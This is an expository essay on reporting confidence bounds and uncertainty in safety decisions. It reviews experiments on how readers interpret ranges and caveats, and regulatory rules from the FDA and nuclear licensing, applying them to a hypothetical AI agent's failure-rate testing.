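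The students' estimates were fairly accurate after they saw a 60% or 75% range, but too low after a 90% or 95% range. Rinne and Mazzocco also worked out which distribution best matched each student's three answers. A flat distribution, with every total equally likely, fitted best for 16% of students after the 60% range and for 48% after the 95% range. On average, the latter group put the chance of a total within 6 inches at about 48%, instead of 68%. Halving both the range and its probability gives about 48%.

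Students who were good at maths also made this mistake. After the 95% range, a flat distribution matched the guesses of 52% of the students with the highest maths scores and 35% of those with the lowest. This fits poorly with Dieckmann and colleagues' finding that more numerate people tend to picture a bell curve. However, Rinne and Mazzocco's classification is noisy because it rests on only three quick guesses from each student for each range.

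Rinne and Mazzocco's results suggest adding a range at a moderate confidence level when readers need a sense of the likely values. Løhre and colleagues also mention giving both a narrow and a wide range, but warn that this complicates the message. For the agent, the developer could report an upper bound of 1 in 4,300 at 50% confidence beside the bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95%. Both are above the limit, so reporting both would do no harm. After 10,000 clean tasks, however, the 50% bound would be 1 in 14,400, which is within the limit, while the 95% bound would be 1 in 3,300, which is still above it. Someone who wanted to release the agent could then quote only the 50% bound. When two bounds fall on opposite sides of the limit, the developer should say which one the decision rule uses.

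#### Just outside the range

Once people know what happened, they judge a range mainly by whether the outcome fell inside it. In one experiment, 248 Americans read two geologists' forecasts of how far a flood would reach from a river. One gave a 50% probability of 4 to 7 km, and the other a 90% probability of 2 to 9 km. The forecasts are compatible because roughly the same bell curve fits both. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, which was always outside the narrow range but within the wide one. They rated each forecast from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct). The wide forecast averaged 6.1 and the narrow one 3.2, even though outcomes should fall outside a 50% range half the time.

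Adding a best estimate to the range didn't change this. Teigen and colleagues told 170 Norwegian students about a flood that reached 8 km. Some had seen a forecast of 5 to 7 km, with 6 km most likely, and others a forecast of 2 to 8 km, with 5 km most likely. The students rated the wider forecast as more correct, even though its best estimate was further from the outcome. Seeing the confidence levels made no clear difference.

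An evaluator who reports a narrow range looks more expert at first but is more likely to look wrong later. An evaluator who expects others to judge them in hindsight has a reason to make bounds looser than the data require.

For the agent, the habit would draw attention to the bound instead of the limit. If customers' records later showed one serious failure in 900 tasks, many people would say the bound of 1 in 1,000 had been wrong, though one in 20 such bounds can be wrong even when the tester does everything properly. They would say the developer had got it right if the records showed one failure in 1,100 tasks, even though the agent would then be failing at nine times the limit.

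Softer wording makes the end of a range seem a less firm limit. Teigen and colleagues gave 195 students an expert forecast that a lake would rise by 20 to 60 cm and asked them to complete a forecast that it "can" rise by some amount, and 79% wrote 60. When the lake then rose by 70 cm, these students still considered the "can" forecast fairly accurate. For an upper bound on a failure rate, "at most 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence" is better than "could be as high as 1 in 1,000". The second wording could get a developer the same leniency, but it doesn't claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

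### Graphs

When several models or experts disagree, an author can draw every forecast as a separate curve, which is called an *ensemble*, or draw only the outer edges of the set as a probability box. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) compared the two in an online experiment with 156 Americans. Participants imagined they managed a Red Cross budget for protecting alpacas in Peru. Sending blankets for a night cost $1,000, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so sending them was worth the money whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. Each participant first made 18 decisions using one forecast each, then 12 using seven forecasts each, drawn either as curves or as a box.

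The forecasts in this experiment were evenly spread. Sarma and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to the coldest and warmest forecasts. People who saw the box put 77% of the weight on the coldest, and people who saw the curves put 74%, so the choice of graph made almost no difference.

In a second experiment, 142 people saw 20 curves, 19 of them bunched near one edge. People put 86% of the weight on the coldest forecast when the bunch was at the cold end, but only 36% when it was at the warm end. In the warm case, about two in five people seem to have more or less ignored the coldest forecast. A box would have looked the same in both cases, because it shows only the edges.

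Whether readers should trust a cluster of forecasts depends on why the forecasts agree. If 19 teams with separate data reach similar answers, their agreement is good evidence. But METR's eleven alternative ways of fitting its time horizons all used the same tasks, and were only the ones its researchers thought worth trying. If most of them agreed, that might only show that they shared an assumption. A box would be safer for fits like these, while separate curves suit independent forecasts.

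Neither graph led people to the best decisions. They should have sent blankets once the chance of frost reached 20%, but the average participant waited until about 31%. People's caution about the forecasts didn't make up for this high threshold. If the forecasts ranged from 10% to 35%, for example, someone who put 77% of the weight on the worst one would treat the chance as 29% and lean slightly against sending blankets, although a plain average of the two ends, 22.5%, was enough to justify sending them. At least 23 participants in the two experiments said they were being careful for the sake of the alpacas. A graph for a safety decision should therefore show the limit as a line, so that readers don't have to supply their own.

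Drawing the agent's result raises a practical problem. Failure rates that differ by large factors are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the rate by ten, but such a scale has no place for zero. On an ordinary scale from 0 to 1 in 1,000, the limit is a tenth of the way along, which makes it obvious that most of the range lies above it. However, a plain bar would encourage readers to think that every rate is equally likely. The developer could instead plot the chance that an agent with each failure rate would pass the same test:

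| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 tasks without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 74% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the upper bound) | 5% |

This display needs no prior, and it shows that low rates fit best and that the test barely distinguishes an agent at the limit from one at twice the limit. Readers may mistake the right-hand column for the probability that each failure rate is the true one. None of these experiments tested a display like this, so a developer would have to test it on readers first.

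### Do experts read bounds better?

There is less evidence about professionals. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* describes interviews with 217 policymakers at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation. The interviewers showed them the range of projections from 30 climate models and asked for the probability that warming by 2100 would fall into each of four bands. The bands covered every possibility, but only 18% of the policymakers gave probabilities that added up to 100%. A group of 113 business students role-playing as negotiators did about as well.

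Policymakers who work with climate forecasts may thus be no better than students at turning a range into probabilities. This doesn't show that they would make worse decisions, and it is weak evidence about engineers who calculate failure rates for a living. An engineer who knows the rule of three can reconstruct the calculation from the number of tasks without having to imagine a distribution.

The habit of judging a range only by whether it contains the outcome may be harder to break. Teigen and colleagues point out that forecasting researchers score ranges in the same way as the people in these experiments. A regulator often does need a sharp boundary, since a product either complies or doesn't, but that boundary is the regulatory limit. The end of the tester's range is only evidence about which side of the limit the product is on.

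### A template for reporting a bound

With the following items, a specialist can check the calculation and other readers can see whether it settles the decision. The table lists them for the agent and for METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, using an example limit of 100 hours.

| Item | The agent | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Serious failures per task | Human time for tasks that the model completes half the time |
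| Both ends of the range | 0 to 10 per 10,000 tasks | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided | 95%, two-sided |
| Number of trials | 3,000 tasks, no failures | 228 tasks, six to eight attempts at each |
| Main source of width | Too few tasks | Few tasks near 12 hours and none over about 30 |
| Limit | 1 per 10,000 tasks | 100 hours |
| What the result doesn't show | Whether the agent meets the limit, or how it handles tasks that the test left out | What better elicitation would bring out, or how the model handles messy work |

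The range and the limit should be in the same units. Most readers can see at once that 10 per 10,000 is more than 1 per 10,000, but "0.1%" and "1 in 10,000" take a moment to compare. If many of the tasks are variants of a few templates, the number of templates should appear beside the number of tasks.

Authors are probably more tempted to leave out the main source of width than any other item, because it can't be calculated from the test results alone. But it is the item readers can use to work out what to ask for next, which for both systems in the table is new tasks.

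Here is a poor statement of the agent's result:

> In rigorous testing, our agent completed 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. We are 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

The numbers are right, but "less than" makes the failure rate sound small, and without the limit readers can't tell that 0.1% is ten times too high. The second sentence also invites them to take 95% confidence for a 95% probability. With the template, the statement might read:

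> The agent had no serious failures, such as deleting a customer's records, in 3,000 test tasks. That is too few tasks to show whether it meets the limit of 1 serious failure per 10,000 tasks. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 10 per 10,000. Rates near zero fit the result best, but an agent exactly at the limit would also have no serious failures in 3,000 tasks 74% of the time. Showing that the agent meets the limit, at the same confidence level, would take about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure. These figures assume that the tasks were independent and similar to customers' tasks, and that the checking program caught every serious failure. None of the test tasks involved moving a database.

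The better statement is about four times as long, and people who quote it will shorten it. The developer should therefore write a short version too: "The agent had no serious failures in 3,000 tasks, which is too few to tell whether it meets its limit of 1 in 10,000." This version leaves out the bound, so nobody can mistake it for the expected failure rate.

The template is untested. A developer could check a draft by asking a dozen colleagues who had no part in the test to read it, then say whether the agent meets the limit and how many serious failures to expect in a million tasks. Anyone who answers "yes" to the first question or "1,000" to the second has misread the draft.

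## Ratings, caveats and the reader's trust

In the fuller statement of the agent's result, the developer admits that the test was too short to show whether the agent meets its limit. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that such an admission does little to reduce readers' trust in the company, at least when the developer puts numbers on the uncertainty. People who read a range trust its source about as much as people who read a single figure, though they sometimes trust the numbers themselves slightly less.

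### Honest but less competent?

In 1992, the EPA advised its staff that presenting risks thoroughly, including the uncertainties, would raise public confidence in its science. Almost nobody had tested this before Johnson and Slovic (1994) did so for the agency in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*. They used invented news stories about a chemical in drinking water. Some stories gave one estimate of the cancer risk, such as 1 in 1,000. Others added that the true risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten times the estimate.

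The best-known result comes from an experiment with 180 paid volunteers in Oregon. Of the 56 who read a range and recognised it as one, 66% agreed that discussing it made the agency seem more honest, and 34% agreed that it made the agency seem less competent. A member of a later focus group expressed both views, calling the EPA "honest imbeciles".

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. They exclude nearly half of the 180 volunteers, who misreported what their story said about the risk. The question was also leading, because it asked whether the discussion made the agency seem more honest. When Johnson and Slovic compared people who had read a range with people who had read a single figure, the two groups rated the honesty of the information similarly.

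In Johnson and Slovic's last experiment, with 217 people, the stories explained where the uncertainty came from and added that uncertainty is typical of science. The range still had no significant effect on ratings of the agency's honesty or competence. Those ratings depended much more on general attitudes, such as trust in the government. They suggested that the EPA play down its claim that explaining uncertainty builds confidence.

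Later findings were also mixed. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a follow-up in which equal numbers of people agreed and disagreed that a range made the government seem honest. In Johnson's later analysis of several studies, 25 to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8 to 20% took it as the opposite.

### Ranges and verbal admissions

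In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) measured trust in a number separately from trust in the people who produced it. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. One group read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. A second group also read a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives each group's average ratings, where higher numbers mean more trust.

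| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal admission | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across four such experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The verbal admission lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. Van der Bles and colleagues then tested ranges on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a live article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Some versions added the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it as much as other readers did.

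Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the Covid pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and admitting the uncertainty in words lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal admission significantly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

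Kerr and colleagues ran two studies, and no form of uncertainty raised trust in either, which gives little support to the EPA's original hope. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust. Twenty-three of them found no effect individually. Most of the experiments used fictitious settings without a real communicator, which seriously limits how well the results apply to a company with a product to sell.

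The kind of uncertainty may also matter. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect.

### Whether readers notice the width

Loose bounds are usually much wider than the ranges in these experiments. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed. In a British study by Kerr and colleagues, a forecast of 591 Covid deaths a day seemed no more uncertain to people who also saw its range, 371 to 1,081.

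A range may preserve trust partly because readers don't take in how wide it is. Van der Bles and colleagues found that the more uncertain people thought a number was, the less they trusted it. If the agent's developer makes readers notice that the upper bound is ten times the limit, some will probably trust the bound less as a guide to the agent's safety. That is the right reaction, and it need not reduce their trust in the developer.

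The closest example to a loose bound in these experiments was a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is almost 13 times the bottom. People who saw the estimate and the range trusted the number about as much as people who saw the estimate alone. Among people who saw only the range, trust in the number was about half a point lower, but trust in the civil servants responsible was not significantly lower. After a clean run there is no obvious best estimate to report, so the agent's developer may have to accept a similar small loss of trust in the number.

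Admitting uncertainty early can preserve trust later. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented announcement that a new Covid vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When the finding later changed, people lost less trust in the health authority if it had stated the uncertainty at the start. A developer whose agent has had a short run without failures is in a similar position, because the first serious failure in use may well come later.

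### When a range becomes a word

Many reports replace the range with a word such as "low" or "unlikely". In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped found the profession, asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what probability they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff uses the case in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012) to show how leaders could read the same forecast and act very differently.

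Scientists who work on small risks disagree even more. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) describes a survey of senior EPA science advisers about what it means to call a chemical "likely" or "not likely" to cause cancer. The lowest probability that an adviser would call "likely" varied by a factor of 10,000. The ranges for the two terms overlapped, so advisers could apply opposite terms to the same probability.

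Words are especially poor at describing very small probabilities. Dhami and Mandel report in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (2022) that people use at most about ten probability terms and read terms for chances below 10% as meaning much higher ones. A reader told that a serious failure is "very unlikely" can't tell whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the agent's limit lies between those rates.

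It can also be unclear whether a word describes how likely something is or how bad it would be. Before a meeting about avian flu in 2005, public health experts mostly put the chance that the virus would soon spread efficiently between people at around 10%. Technology experts at the same meeting gave higher figures. Fischhoff suspects they had noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability was high. But the health experts had good reason to worry about a 10% chance, because they expected such a virus to kill about 15% of the people it infected.

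People still describe risks in words partly because words suit the writer. Dhami and Mandel find that writers generally prefer to use words while readers generally prefer numbers, and that vague terms help forecasters keep their credibility after a mistake. A developer who calls a risk "low" is hard to prove wrong, but customers' records can contradict a bound of 1 in 1,000.

Labels help some readers. In *Making sense of uncertainty*, Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012) gave people tables of the expected consequences of different environmental policies. A label such as "High" or "Low" uncertainty made the general idea easier to grasp and drew attention to uncertainty that readers might have missed among the numbers. People did better with numerical ranges when asked about a specific outcome. Some participants also gave the labels too much weight and made choices that conflicted with their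 own stated values.

### Two ratings instead of one

A single label becomes ambiguous when a reviewer adjusts it for weak evidence. Suppose the developer calls a failure rate "very low" if it is below 1 in 50,000 and "low" if it is between that and 1 in 10,000. An older agent has failed seriously 20 times in 400,000 tasks, or 1 in 20,000, so its rating is "low". The new agent has only its 3,000 clean tasks, but engineers who know similar agents expect it to fail about once in 100,000. That rate would be "very low", but the evidence is thin, so a careful reviewer raises the rating to "low".

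| | Older agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 95% upper bound from testing | 1 in 13,800 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Single rating | Low | Low |
| Two ratings | Low risk, strong evidence | Very low risk, weak evidence |

A manager who sees "low" twice will treat the agents alike. Yet the older agent has shown that it meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, while the new one still needs about 27,000 more clean tasks. The pair of ratings makes this difference visible. It also lets a regulator who distrusts the engineers' guess set it aside. (The same question arises for AI developers' own ratings, such as Anthropic's "very low" and "low".)

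Developers have an incentive to leave out the second rating. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 6,489 people in Britain saw an estimate of the share of Covid cases that ended in death. Some were also told the quality of the evidence. Those told it was low generally trusted the estimate less and were less inclined to use it. People responded to an unrated estimate much as they did to one rated "high", which is a reason for regulators to require the rating instead of leaving it to the author.

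In the same experiments, a statement that the quality "could be high or could be low" had much the same effect as calling it low. An evaluator who admits to not having checked yet whether the test tasks resemble real ones should expect readers to react as they would to a known weakness.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has long used two scales, one that turns probabilities into words and one that rates confidence in a finding by the amount of evidence and how much experts agree. Dhami and Mandel report that people's interpretations of the terms in the first scale matched the official ranges only 28% of the time, rising to 54% when the numbers appeared in brackets beside the words. When researchers instead offered a table of definitions, or pop-up definitions on a screen, only about half of the participants used them.

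Rating confidence separately from likelihood can confuse readers. If a finding is "likely" with "low confidence", a reader may not know whether to lower the probability or imagine a wider range around it. In a safety report, "low risk, low confidence" sounds doubly reassuring, although the second "low" means the evidence is weak. Describing the evidence as "strong" or "weak" avoids that confusion. But neither rating shows whether the range contains the limit, so the numbers should appear alongside the ratings.

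### What official guidance asks for

The Institute of Medicine wrote its 2013 report for the EPA, which had asked how to communicate uncertainty to decision-makers, journalists and citizens. The institute advised the agency to put bounds on the uncertainty and describe how it might affect the decision, whatever format the agency chose. It found that the EPA sometimes analyzed uncertainty extensively but often put the analyses in appendices. The summaries left out the ranges of possible outcomes, so an official who read only the summary might see just single figures.

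Van der Bles and colleagues note that the European Food Safety Authority has also committed to being open about uncertainty. Dhami and Mandel list food safety among the fields in which international bodies use a fixed set of probability terms, each with a numerical range. Their evidence on the climate panel's scale suggests that the range needs to appear beside the term every time, and that many readers misunderstand the terms even then.

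The Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, guidance for analysts in the British government, gives more practical advice. It considers a long list of caveats unhelpful and recommends putting the two or three that matter most at the front, with an explanation of what each means for the decision. For the agent, these might be:

- The test was a tenth of the length needed to show that the agent meets its limit, so a clean result is not a pass.
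- The test included no tasks that involve moving a database, so it gives no evidence that the agent can do them safely.

The first caveat without its second half would be "the sample size was limited", which appears in so many reports that readers skip it.

The toolkit also warns that as a document passes between officials, its central figure tends to stay while the caveats disappear. It advises analysts to ask to see later documents before they go out. A developer can seldom do that with journalists, so it has another reason to write its own short version of the result.

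Some of the toolkit's advice is harder to apply to loose bounds. It tells analysts not to present a range as final when they know it omits substantial uncertainties, and suggests that giving no numbers may be better when they have quantified little. But in the trust experiments, purely verbal admissions reduced trust more than ranges did, and readers need numbers to compare a result with a limit. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, leaves out errors in the human times. Publishing the interval with that omission stated beside it seems better than withholding it. But if an omitted problem could easily outweigh everything in the range, it should be stated before the range.

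The toolkit advises analysts not to use 95% intervals by default, and to agree with decision-makers on how much risk to plan for. For a safety limit, they should agree on this before the test, so that nobody can pick a convenient level afterwards.

### Why experts leave the uncertainty out

Fischhoff gives several reasons why experts keep quiet about uncertainty, and thinks decision-makers can do something about each. Some experts feel that a probability conveys more precision than they have, while others think the uncertainty is too obvious to mention. In both cases, the decision-maker should tell the experts what depends on the uncertainty. The agent's testers may report only "no serious failures" if all they know is that their manager wants the results. They are more likely to add that 3,000 tasks can't show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 if they know that release depends on it.

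Other experts expect readers to misunderstand, but Fischhoff replies that the message is often at fault. Most people know what a 70% chance means, but many Americans are unsure whether a 70% chance of rain refers to the chance of measurable rain at the weather station, which is the correct meaning, or to the share of the day or the area. A safety report has the same problem if it gives a failure rate without defining a serious failure or specifying whether the rate is per task or per user. Fischhoff recommends asking a few non-experts to paraphrase a message before it goes out.

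Fear of punishment is harder to remove. An expert who admits doubt may lose out to a more confident colleague, or take the blame when an unlikely event happens. Fischhoff's remedy is to judge forecasts in sets. When weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, so their confidence is justified. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the foreign policy experts he studied were generally overconfident. A developer could keep a similar record of its evaluators' bounds and compare them with failure rates in use. Out of 40 bounds at 95% confidence, about two could fail without anyone having made a mistake. If ten fail, the tests probably differ from real use in a way the evaluators missed.

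Some experts don't know how to express uncertainty to a professional standard. Fischhoff advises decision-makers to insist on an established format, such as a lowest value, a highest value and a few in between, and to learn enough to read it. Senior officials can demand this from the experts who brief them, but members of the public usually can't. An agent's customers therefore depend on the developer or a regulator to ask for it.

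## Which end of a bound regulators compare with the limit

A regulator who insists on seeing both ends of a range still needs a rule for which figure must be below the agent's limit of 1 serious failure in 10,000 tasks. It could be the upper end of the range, the mean or the lower end. The table shows how much the choice matters after a clean run, using the flat prior from earlier sections for the mean.

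| Figure that must be below 1 in 10,000 | Its value after 3,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end, 95% confidence | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Upper end, 70% confidence | 1 in 2,500 | 12,000 |
| Mean, with a flat prior | 1 in 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Lower end | 0 | None |

The choice also determines who bears the *burden of proof*, meaning who loses when there is too little evidence to decide. If the upper end has to meet the limit, the developer must show that the agent is safe, and even an excellent agent stays off the market if it has only had a short test.

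If the regulator can block only agents whose lower end is above the limit, it must show that an agent is dangerous. At 95% confidence, this would take two serious failures in the 3,000 tasks, which would put the lower end at about 1 in 8,400. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks on average, five times the limit, has a 56% chance of having fewer than two failures in the test, in which case the regulator could not block it.

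If regulators compare the mean with the limit, the burden of proof depends on the prior. Under a flat prior, an untested agent's expected failure rate is one half, so the developer has to bring evidence. But if the regulator accepts a prior with a mean of 1 in 20,000, based on similar agents, this agent passes before its first test.

The rule also affects how much a developer will want to test. A developer with a good agent gains from a longer test if regulators compare the upper end of the bound with the limit. If they use the lower end instead, each extra task only gives them another chance to find that the agent exceeds the limit.

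As with the confidence level, everyone involved should agree on the rule before the test. If the agent completes 15,000 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound is 1 in 5,000, which exceeds the limit. But the 70% bound is 1 in 12,500 and the mean is 1 in 15,000, and both meet the limit.

### Heart risk from diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, used an explicit rule of this kind for about eleven years. Companies had long developed drugs for type 2 diabetes by showing that they lowered blood sugar, but some of these drugs seemed to harm the heart. The FDA (2018) later listed the cases that had caused concern. In trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups. The risk ratio was 2.23, but with so few events, its 95% interval ran from 1.07 to 4.66.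 In 2007, a combined analysis of 42 trials suggested that another drug, rosiglitazone, raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%.

In July 2008, most of the FDA's outside advisers considered an upper limit of 1.2 to 1.4 on the hazard ratio reasonable. (A hazard ratio is a risk ratio that accounts for when events happen.) The agency's guidance that December, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), used two limits. Companies were to compare heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease among patients on the new drug with those in a control group, and calculate a two-sided 95% interval for the risk ratio.

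| Upper end of the 95% interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Above 1.8 | The company needs more data, usually from a large safety trial, before it applies for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug, but generally requires a further trial to show that the ratio is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA can approve the drug, and generally requires no further heart trial |

This put the burden of proof on the companies, which had to rule out the harm for every new diabetes drug, even those whose trials had shown no sign of it. The second limit let a drug go on sale before its maker had met the full standard, which moved some of the risk of a wrong decision to the first patients.

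The FDA also considered the point estimate, warning that 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper end below 1.8. The interval for a ratio is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of 1.5 with an upper end of 1.8 has a lower end of about 1.25 (1.5²/1.8). Every value in that range means extra heart attacks, strokes or deaths, so the agency was in effect also comparing the lower end with 1.

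#### How many events the limits required

The width of the interval depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the number of patients. For a trial with two equal groups and d events in total,

upper end ≈ estimate × e^(3.92/√d)

Before the guidance, the trials submitted for saxagliptin had produced 40 events, those for liraglutide 38 and those for alogliptin 18. With 40 events split evenly between two equal groups, the upper end would be 1.86, so a drug that had no effect on the heart could easily have failed to meet even the looser limit. The later trials of the same three drugs had 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events. With 1,222 events split evenly, the upper end would be 1.12.

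A company also has to allow for chance variation in its trial's results. By the standard calculation, a trial needs 122 events to give a drug with no effect on the heart a 90% chance of meeting the limit of 1.8. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide in 3,297 patients, planned for at least that many. Meeting the limit of 1.3 with the same chance takes 611 events, five times as many.

The quickest way to collect events is to enrol people who are likely to have them. The earlier trials had mostly excluded patients with recent or serious heart disease, although such patients would take the drugs once they were on sale. The FDA asked for more of these patients, and in the later saxagliptin trial nearly 80% of patients had established cardiovascular disease. Some of the agency's advisers thought this was too many, since more than 70% of adults with diabetes don't have cardiovascular disease. The new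 trials had much less random error, but their results applied less well to the typical patient. A developer who fills a test with difficult tasks to see more failures faces the same trade-off.

#### What the trials found and cost

By October 2018, the FDA had results from eight trials conducted under the guidance, and none showed an increased risk of the events it covered. *Exposure–Response Analysis of Cardiovascular Outcome Trials With Incretin-Based Therapies* gives hazard ratios of 1.00 for saxagliptin and 0.96 for alogliptin. Several drugs turned out to protect the heart, although the rule was not designed to detect benefit. The hazard ratio was 0.87 for liraglutide and 0.74 for injected semaglutide. *GLP-1 receptor agonists beyond glycemic control* reports that a later analysis of nine trials of drugs in their class, with 69,730 patients, found 13% fewer events. The FDA went on to approve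 liraglutide and empagliflozin, another of the tested drugs, for reducing deaths from heart disease, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*.

The trials also found harms that didn't count towards the limit. More patients went to hospital with heart failure on saxagliptin than in the control group. The trial of alogliptin, a similar drug, found an increase of about the same size, but that trial was shorter and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Trials of canagliflozin found more amputations among patients taking the drug. An upper bound of 1.3 on one kind of harm doesn't limit the others, and these harms were found only because the trials were large and long.

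Small differences in an interval's upper end sometimes greatly changed how people interpreted a trial. *The Role of Sodium Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* gives intervals of 0.74 to 0.99 for empagliflozin and 0.84 to 1.03 for dapagliflozin, a related drug. Only the first counts as evidence of a benefit, because its upper end is below 1, although the two intervals overlap for most of their length. Bailey (2019), in *FDA guidance on cardiovascular risk of antidiabetic therapies*, notes that upper ends just above or below 1 had caused considerable disagreement about what the trials meant.

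According to Bailey, each trial probably cost $200 million to $500 million. At the FDA's 2018 advisory meeting, the diabetes specialist Robert Ratner counted 26 trials with more than 190,000 patients, so by Bailey's estimate the programme would have cost about $5 billion to $13 billion. Katz had warned that such a large investment could divert money from studying other possible risks of particular drugs.

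Healio's *FDA committee debates merit of CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018) describes the arguments at that meeting. Ratner thought the FDA should stop requiring trials whose likely result was "no effect", and that cheaper designs could answer the same question. Jennifer Green of Duke University replied that a neutral result is useful to doctors because most patients eventually take several of these drugs. Green also didn't want a lasting decision to rest on what "10 or so drugs do to people".

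The committee voted 10 to 9 that companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk for every new diabetes drug, even if there was no sign of one, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). A majority wanted to replace the two limits. Many members supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5, which would take about 256 events to rule out by the calculation above.

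#### Why the FDA replaced the rule

In March 2020, the agency withdrew the guidance and proposed a different approach. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) gives two main reasons. No trial had found an increased risk of the events in question, and the advisers wanted the agency to require post-approval trials only for drugs whose own data raised concern.

The draft would replace the general limit on the risk ratio with a minimum amount of evidence: 4,000 patient-years of treatment with the new drug in late-stage trials, including at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. It also sets minimum numbers of patients who are over 65 or have kidney or heart disease. If patients had one event per 100 years of treatment, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and as many in a control group would yield about 80 events. An even split between the groups would put the upper end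 of the confidence interval at about 1.55. The FDA could still ask a company to rule out a specific risk that had shown up earlier.

For the AI agent, the equivalent rule would require the developer to run 30,000 tasks of specified kinds, without setting how many failures are permitted. Such a rule prevents very loose bounds, but the regulator must judge each result after seeing it.

It is hard to say whether the 2008 rule was worthwhile. The clean record could mean that the fear was exaggerated, or that the rule worked, because a company that suspected a problem would probably have dropped the drug before paying for a trial. The record also became slightly less clean after the FREEDOM trial, which tested an implanted pump that releases the diabetes drug exenatide in about 4,150 patients. Ruff and colleagues reported in 2022 a hazard ratio of 1.21, with a 95% interval of 0.90 to 1.63. The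 upper end, 1.63, would have met the old rule's limit of 1.8 but not its limit of 1.3. The FDA's advisers voted unanimously against the pump in 2023, partly because of kidney injuries.

### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, compares an upper end with the limit in some decisions and a mean in others.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses an upper end for accidents that a reactor must be able to withstand. If a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water, emergency pumps have to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Engineers can't test this by breaking pipes in real reactors, so they simulate the accident. Many of the inputs are uncertain, such as how fast heat passes from the fuel to the water. The commission accepts an analysis that meets the *95/95 criterion*, which requires 95% confidence that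 at least 95% of the possible outcomes stay below the limit.

Engineers often show this by running the simulation 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. If more than 5% of possible outcomes exceeded the limit, the chance that all 59 runs would stay below it would be less than 0.95^59, or 4.85%. With 58 runs it would be 5.1%, slightly too high. The statistician Samuel Wilks published the method in 1941. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs.

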